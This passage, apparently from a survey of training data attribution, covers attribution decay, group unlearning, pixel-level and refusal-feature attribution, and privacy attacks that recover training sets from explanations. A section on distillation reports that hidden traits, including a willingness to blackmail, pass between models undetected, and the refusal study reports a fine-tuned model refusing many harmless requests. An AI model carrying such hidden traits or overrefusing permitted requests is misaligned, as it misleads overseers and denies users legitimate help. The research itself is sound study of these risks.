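Duplicated images are a harder case for the counterfactual radius. Suppose the training data contain 500 copies of the *Mona Lisa* from 500 websites, and a model reproduces the painting perfectly. Removing any one copy leaves 499, so the output hardly changes and the radius is close to zero. By this measure, a nearly exact copy would count as one of the least attributable images the model can produce. Treating all the copies as one source solves the problem, but requires finding them all, including cropped and recolored versions. If the model instead copied a picture that appears only once in the data, removing that picture should change the output a great deal.

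Gifford suggests that companies should adopt these methods to show, for copyright purposes, that their outputs are not derived from individual works. A small radius would support that claim only if the company had grouped the copies correctly. James Grimmelmann, a Cornell law professor quoted by MIT, concludes more cautiously that attribution will probably fail for interesting models, and that courts will need other ways to assess copying.

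The evidence for attribution decay is good for the models tested, which are image models, mostly ensembles built for the purpose, with training sets thousands of times smaller than those of commercial generators. In the 2024 paper, Dai and Gifford extrapolated their trend to 100 million images and predicted differences that people could barely see, but no experiment has come near that size. They have not tested language models either. Work by Sindlinger and colleagues suggests that something similar may happen there, because their language model retained most of its facts after they removed the sentences stating them. But when a rare name or number occurs in a single document, the model has no other source for it.

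### Removing a whole group

If single examples matter too little to measure, we can instead measure the effect of groups, such as all pictures in a certain style. *GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect of removing a group from a diffusion model's training data. It starts from the finished model and uses machine unlearning, a short period of extra training meant to make a model behave as if it had never been trained on certain data, instead of retraining without each group or adding up scores for individual images.

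The extra training is meant to keep the model's noise predictions unchanged on images outside the group. On noisy versions of images from the group, the model should predict the noise as though the underlying picture were a similar one from outside the group. For text-to-image models, Murata and colleagues keep the prompt's content but replace its style, so that when asked for a dog in an abstract style, the model makes the predictions it would make for, say, a sketch of a dog.

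They then compare how well the two models account for a generated image $x$:

$$\text{score}_k(x) = \text{ELBO}(x;\, \text{full model}) - \text{ELBO}(x;\, \text{model without group } k).$$

The ELBO, or evidence lower bound, is a lower bound on the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the image, and it is much easier to calculate than the probability itself. A large positive score means that the model fits the image less well after unlearning the group.

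Murata and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, treating each of its ten categories as a group. They retrained the model leaving out one category at a time, then checked how often each method and retraining identified the same category as the one that most influenced a generated image. The test covered 2,048 images.

| Method | Agreement on the top category | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| GUDA | 72.7% | 2 hours |
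| DAS, a gradient method | 71.6% | 35 hours |
| Visual similarity | 66.2% | under a minute |
| D-TRAK, a version of TRAK for diffusion models | 60.9% | 31 hours |
| TRAK | 11.8% | 31 hours |
| Retraining | – | 208 hours |

GUDA's main advantage over DAS is speed. Picking the category that looks most like the image does nearly as well, which is not surprising when categories look as different as ships and frogs. The rankings were much less reliable below the top few places, and over all ten categories, GUDA's had a correlation of only 0.27 with those from retraining. Some of the disagreement may be noise, since the researchers retrained only one model per category.

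Artistic styles were harder to attribute. The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 60 styles and tested 16 of them. GUDA identified the same most influential style as retraining for 46 percent of the images, compared with 34 percent for visual similarity and about 6 percent for guessing. Retraining here meant repeating the fine-tuning from the same pretrained model. Stable Diffusion's vast pretraining data probably included similar styles, so the experiment measures what the fine-tuning images added, not where the model's knowledge of a style came from.

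GUDA also doesn't contradict attribution decay. Two rankings can agree on which group comes first even if every group has a small effect. The two methods also measure different behavior. Dai and Gifford compare the pictures that two models produce from the same noise, while Murata and colleagues compare the probabilities that two models assign to one picture. And someone has to define GUDA's groups beforehand, which is easy for artistic styles but impossible if nobody knows what the relevant examples have in common.

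### A trait that no document shows

This can happen in distillation, which trains one model, the student, on responses written by another, the teacher. The student may pick up the teacher's unwanted traits along with its skills. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, November 2026) cites experiments in which negative emotion, a willingness to blackmail and political censorship passed from one model to another. Traits can pass on even after researchers remove every document that obviously displays them. A person who read the remaining documents one by one might find nothing wrong with them.

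Rosser and colleagues studied a controlled version of the problem, using one dataset from a teacher with a hidden preference and another from a teacher without it. They report that a method called GradDiff can identify the preference without a description of what to look for. Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026) gives further details, which deserve some caution because a language model wrote this summary of the study. According to the summary, the teachers favored Ronald Reagan, Catholicism, Stalin or the United Kingdom, and GradDiff turned up US politics, devotional language, Soviet history and British spelling, respectively. If so, the signal was not completely invisible, since a slight excess of British spellings across thousands of responses is a clue even though a single one means nothing.

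The researchers also tried to remove the preference by replacing documents with their counterparts from the neutral teacher. According to Barlark, the trained student originally mentioned the favored subject 63 percent of the time. The table shows the rate after replacing 1 percent of the documents.

| How the researchers chose the documents | Mention rate |
|---|---|
| At random | 61% |
| By a language model that read them | 54% |
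| By MAGIC | 37% |
| By SwapMagic, a new method | 31% |

If these figures are right, a signal spread over a whole dataset can still be very uneven. A small set of documents accounted for about half of the effect, and methods that follow the training process found that set far better than a reader did. But replacing a document adds a neutral example as well as removing a biased one, so the drop doesn't measure only what the original documents contributed. The matched datasets also made the task unusually easy, the calculations took a lot of compute, and early attempts in more realistic settings failed.

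Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, went further by using meaningless data. They trained language models to continue lists of random numbers and estimated how much each number pushed a model toward naming a certain animal, such as the elephant, as its favorite. They then trained new copies on the same lists, skipping some numbers according to these estimates, and the copies' favorite animals changed. The result is preliminary, and Long and Paulo are unsure why the method works. The most effective numbers differed between models, and even between runs of the same training recipe with different seeds or data orders.

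## Whether influential examples explain a prediction

A developer with perfect influence scores for Long and Paulo's random numbers would know which ones to skip in training, but could read them all without learning why the model prefers elephants. The photographs behind the "keyboard" answer would at least be easier to interpret. Suppose their scores were correct, and the highest-scoring photographs showed pens beside keyboards and were labeled "keyboard". How much would that explain about the answer?

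### The case for training examples

The argument that influential examples explain a prediction starts from the fact that the training data shaped the model. Bacha and George write that networks learn the features they use "entirely from the training set". If most training photographs of cows show grassy fields, for example, a network may mistake a cow in a desert for a camel. "Entirely" is too strong, because the random seed and the architecture also affect what a network learns. But the argument requires only that the data made a large difference, which the random-label experiment supports.

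The next premise is that people can read examples but not weights. Bacha and George add that examples suit the way people reason, because people often justify a judgment by pointing to a familiar case. The premise is convincing for photographs and short texts, less so for a hospital record with 127 entries, and false for random numbers. Even when a person can read an example, what they see in it may not be what the network learned from it.

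Knowing which examples influenced a prediction often helps a developer repair the model, but a successful repair doesn't prove that the diagnosis was right. Luo and colleagues investigated why rewriting influential examples changed a model's behavior far more than deleting them. Many of the examples involved questions without a reliable answer, and in some of these the original response had failed to decline. Examples from both ends of the influence ranking activated the model's internal representation of unanswerable questions much more strongly than average, though other examples activated it more strongly still. The influence scores had apparently identified examples on the right subject whose responses left room for change.

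### How a model came to be and how it now computes

The model $f(x) = wx$ learns $w = 3$ from an example with input 2 and answer 6. It learns the same value from an example with input 1 and answer 3, and a programmer could also set $w = 3$ by hand. All three models use the same mechanism to answer the query $x = 5$, multiplying 5 by 3 to get 15, even though they got their weights in different ways.

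Models with the same influential examples can also follow different rules. The two runs of the two-weight model had the same training example, with the same influence, but one ended with the rule $x_1 + 2x_2$ and the other with $3x_1 + x_2$. A reader could not tell from a list of influential examples which rule either model follows.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the philosophy of science to describe what explaining a mechanism requires. A causal-mechanistic explanation identifies the relevant parts of a system and traces their interactions from cause to effect without gaps. A statistical explanation requires only that knowing one thing changes the probability of another, as knowing that the weather is hot raises the probability of high ice cream sales.

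An influence score based on retraining is more than a correlation, because it comes from changing the data and observing the result. But it does not show how the photograph affects the answer through all of training and everything the network computes. Even ExPLAIND, which tracks the arithmetic of every training step, does not identify the rule the network learned.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish explanations that only reproduce a model's outputs from explanations whose intermediate steps match the network's activity layer by layer. They want the second kind, and a list of training examples doesn't qualify because it has no intermediate steps. On their view, knowing how a model was trained gives people an outside reason to believe its predictions, much like knowing that it has usually been right. A doctor who learns that a network was trained on thousands of carefully labeled scans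 has some reason to trust it, but still doesn't know what it detected in a particular scan.

The training history is still as valuable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on what a person wants to do with it, and a developer who wants to know where a network picked up a false association has to look at its training. Someone could trace the "keyboard" answer through every filter without finding out whether the association came from wrong labels or from people often photographing pens on desks. Studying the mechanism may not give a single answer either, because researchers have so far found many circuits that account for the same behavior, although Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network has one ideal explanation of its workings.

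### Which part of an example mattered

A training photograph of a pen beside a keyboard could have influenced the network through the keys, the desk or the lighting. Bacha and George's method, training feature attribution, scores each pixel of the photograph to find out which parts mattered. They scale the loss gradients of the query and the training example to length 1, as in TrackStar, and take their inner product. A pixel's score is how much this inner product would change if the pixel changed slightly. To reduce noise, they average the scores over 50 copies of the photograph with small random alterations.

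Bacha and George's best demonstration uses a network trained to tell sheep from cows. They added a red square to the corner of the training photographs of sheep but not to the test photographs. The network learned to rely on the square and often misclassified sheep without it as cows. Grad-CAM, a common method for highlighting the important parts of an image, mostly highlighted the sheep in the test photographs. It couldn't highlight the square, because those photographs didn't contain one. The most influential training photographs showed sheep with the square, and the pixel scores were highest on the square. When they added the square to a larger share of the sheep photographs, the network made more errors on sheep and the scores for the square rose.

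Here the training history explains an error that the query alone can't, because the network had learned to expect a feature that the query lacked. But the researchers had planted the square and knew where to look. A map of important pixels also shows only a location, not whether the network relied on the square's color, shape or position in the corner.

Bacha and George also tested the pixel scores on CIFAR-10, using 1,000 pairs, each with a test picture and an influential picture. They kept some of the influential picture's pixels, replaced the rest with the dataset's average color, and trained the network for one more step on the result. If the scores are right, keeping the highest-scoring pixels should lower the loss on the test picture more than keeping random ones.

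| Share of pixels kept | Change in loss, highest-scoring pixels | Change in loss, random pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.156 | −0.083 |
| 20% | −0.078 | +0.083 |
| 50% | −0.066 | −0.009 |
| 70% | −0.100 | −0.079 |
| 100% | −0.218 | −0.218 |

The highest-scoring pixels did better, although at 70 percent the difference was within the margin of error. Yet keeping the highest-scoring 70 percent of a picture had less than half the effect of keeping all of it, so the effect of these pixels depends on the others. Partly erased pictures may also confuse the network. More importantly, the influential pictures came from a tenth of the data that Bacha and George had held back from training. The test therefore can't show which pixels shaped the network, only which would help if training continued.

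Pixels are a poor unit for other kinds of data. *ARIA* (2026) divides the influence of training songs on generated music into musical aspects, five for written notes and three for audio. It checks whether the top-ranked songs resemble one another in a given aspect more than randomly chosen songs do. This is more useful to a copyright lawyer than a list of influential songs alone. But songs that share one aspect may share others too, so resemblance alone does not prove which aspect influenced the output.

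### Which internal features an example changed

*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) tries to determine how each training example changes the relationship between a model's internal features and its behavior. The method follows many features at once, whereas Concept Influence uses an internal direction to measure one trait at a time.

Researchers studied how Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, refuses requests. They used a sparse autoencoder to extract 12,288 features from one layer's activity and kept the 75 that differed most clearly between harmful and harmless requests. They then fitted a linear regression on these features to predict the log-probability that the model begins its answer with "I can't". The regression's 75 coefficients serve as a readable summary of the model's refusal policy. For each of 200 fine-tuning examples, they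 took one training step from the original model and calculated how the coefficients would change.

A coefficient can change because the log-probability of refusal changed or because the feature's value did. Suppose the regression had only one feature, one request and no penalty on large coefficients. If the feature's value is 2 and the log-probability is −6, the coefficient is −6/2 = −3. A training step that raises the log-probability to −5 changes the coefficient to −5/2 = −2.5 and makes the model more likely to refuse. A step that raises the feature's value to 2.4 and leaves the log-probability at −6 also changes the coefficient to −2.5, but the model then represents the request differently without being more likely to refuse it.

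Habibi and colleagues therefore report the two effects separately. One feature responded to requests that characterize religious or ethnic groups. Training on refusals of harmful requests and training on answers to harmless ones changed this feature's activity by similar amounts, but training on refusals did more to raise the probability of refusing.

Single examples also had effects that a reader would not expect from their text. One taught the model to refuse to write a story about murdering a warthog. As expected, it strengthened the link between violent scenes and refusal. It also shifted the model's summary toward refusing requests about religious and ethnic groups, and away from refusing requests about copyright permission.

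However, these are changes to the summary, which is rough. For 64 to 70 percent of test requests, it correctly predicted whether the model would refuse. On the mixture of harmful and harmless requests, its accuracy was 69.6 percent, compared with 68.0 percent for always guessing the more common outcome. Some coefficients are also misleading. In five of six experiments, the feature with the largest coefficient in favor of refusal actually accompanied fewer refusals. Habibi and colleagues attribute this to the feature offsetting the others in the regression.

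The influence rankings were fairly stable. Rankings from two sets of harmful requests had a rank correlation of 0.86 and shared 40 of their top 50 examples. Their correlations with rankings from a set that included harmless requests were between 0.63 and 0.72. Rankings were much less stable with only 2,000 requests. A stable ranking can still be wrong, because a regression that omits important features can omit them consistently.

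For a more direct test, Habibi and colleagues removed examples that seemed to mainly affect the wrong features, then retrained the model. In one version, they chose these examples with a numerical threshold. In another, a person compared each flagged example's text with the features it affected most and decided whether to remove it. Another language model judged the answers to 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests.

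| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 74 | 4 | 85.0% |
| Trained on all 200 examples | 97 | 38 | 79.5% |
| Trained without examples removed by threshold | 96 | 36 | 80.0% |
| Trained without examples removed by a person | 96 | 28 | 84.0% |

Removing the examples the person chose prevented ten of the 38 mistaken refusals, but also one correct refusal. This is encouraging, but Habibi and colleagues did not compare it with removing random examples. The training sets also differed in size and in their balance of refusals and answers, and removing refusals could by itself make a model refuse less. The experiment used only one seed, and some of the requests used to select the examples were also used for testing.

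### Lists that are too long or always the same

A long list of attribution scores is readable if a few entries dominate it. If ten training photographs raised the score for "keyboard" by 2 and the other 1.28 million changed it by 0.1 altogether, the ten would be a good summary. If all the photographs contributed equally, the top hundred would account for less than 0.01 percent of the total. The full list would be about a twentieth as long as the list of the network's weights and would cover only one query.

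Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression. A good explanation is shorter than the observations it covers and lets a person predict new ones. By this standard, a million tiny attribution scores explain little, and so do the ten largest if they leave out nearly all of the effect. A statement such as "pens mostly appeared next to keyboards in the training data" would explain more, but someone has to find that pattern in the examples and check that it affected the prediction.

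The list of influential examples can also be nearly the same for every query. *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (2026) notes that in earlier studies a few training items ranked as the most influential for almost every output. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) found something similar in classifiers, where a few unusual records, especially mislabeled ones on the border between classes, strongly influenced the predictions for most possible inputs.

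Attribution scores can be correct without explaining a prediction. Suppose one recording scores 10 for every output, and another scores 3 for one output and 0 for the rest. The first ranks higher even for that one output, but only the second helps explain why the model produced it instead of another. *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* therefore separates an item's influence on the whole model, on a group of related outputs, and on a single output. It found that influence on the whole model or on a group was substantial for every music model and attribution method tested. *ARIA* checked for the same problem and found that some methods returned almost the same songs for different queries.

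People may also mistake resemblance for influence. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026) distinguishes estimates of a training song's influence from searches for songs that resemble the output, and from records of the music a system used as input for a particular piece. Barnett and colleagues (2024) developed a similarity search that compares generated audio with more than 5 million song clips, and checked it in a listening study. But listeners can judge only whether two clips sound alike. The designers of a royalty system have to choose whether to pay for resemblance or influence, and *Computational Copyright* (2023) proposes paying for training music that causally influenced an output.

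### What people need and what researchers have tested

Bacha and George did not test whether their pixel maps help anyone understand a network. The person in Habibi and colleagues' experiment used attribution scores to choose examples and got better results than the threshold did. But nobody reviewed the examples without the scores, so the improvement may have come from careful reading.

More of the human evidence concerns what people want. In *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024) interviewed six people who develop machine learning models and four who use them, all working outside academia in areas such as health care, recruitment and autonomous vehicles. They asked about the participants' work, their difficulties with these systems and the role of training data. They concluded that developers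 had more use for data attribution than people who only use models, and then surveyed 31 developers.

The developers wanted explanations that were reliable and stable, and that they could adapt to their own hunches while debugging. They generally preferred attribution to groups of examples over single ones, whereas most research has concentrated on the effect of removing one example. The sample was small, though, and Nguyen and colleagues recruited the interviewees through their own contacts. They also asked the interviewees what would help them, but didn't measure whether it did.

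Nguyen and colleagues found few user-focused studies in this field. Controlled studies of whether influential examples help people predict or correct a model also seem to be rare. A fairly simple study could show some participants the most influential training examples for a prediction, others the most similar ones, and others random ones. All participants would then predict the model's answers to new queries, or choose which data to change before retraining. Without the group that sees similar examples, researchers could not tell whether people benefited from knowing the causes or merely from seeing relevant examples. Zimmermann and colleagues used a comparable guessing task to measure how well people understood single neurons.

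### Private records in an explanation

Explaining a prediction by showing training examples reveals those examples. If they are medical records, a company that explains a prediction this way shows one patient's data to another.

Shokri and colleagues studied what an attacker could learn by submitting queries and collecting the influential training records returned as explanations. In the simplest attack, the attacker submits a person's record as a query. If the explanation includes that record, it was in the training data. Shokri and colleagues report that training records often appeared in the explanations of the model's predictions for those same records.

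They then tried to recover whole datasets. Random queries soon stopped producing new records because the same few influential records kept coming back. So they designed an algorithm that looks for queries on which the records already found have little influence. For data with many features per record, the algorithm recovered almost the entire training set. For data with fewer features, they submitted the recovered records as new queries and obtained a significant part of the set.

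Explanations that show influential training records are more likely to expose members of minorities, since unusual records tend to have more influence. In Koh and Liang's hospital model, for example, the only four children in the training data had by far the most influence on a wrong prediction for another child. That made the explanation unusually clear, but showing it to the child's family would have exposed all four children's records. When thousands of records share the influence, each appears in explanations less often, but the explanations are also less informative.

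How much privacy is lost by showing training examples depends on who sees them. Developers, who had the most use for data attribution in Nguyen and colleagues' study, often have access to the training data already. A hospital could describe the group to a patient instead of showing its records, for example by saying that the model was trained on data from very few children. That would reveal much less and, in this case, explain the error just as well.
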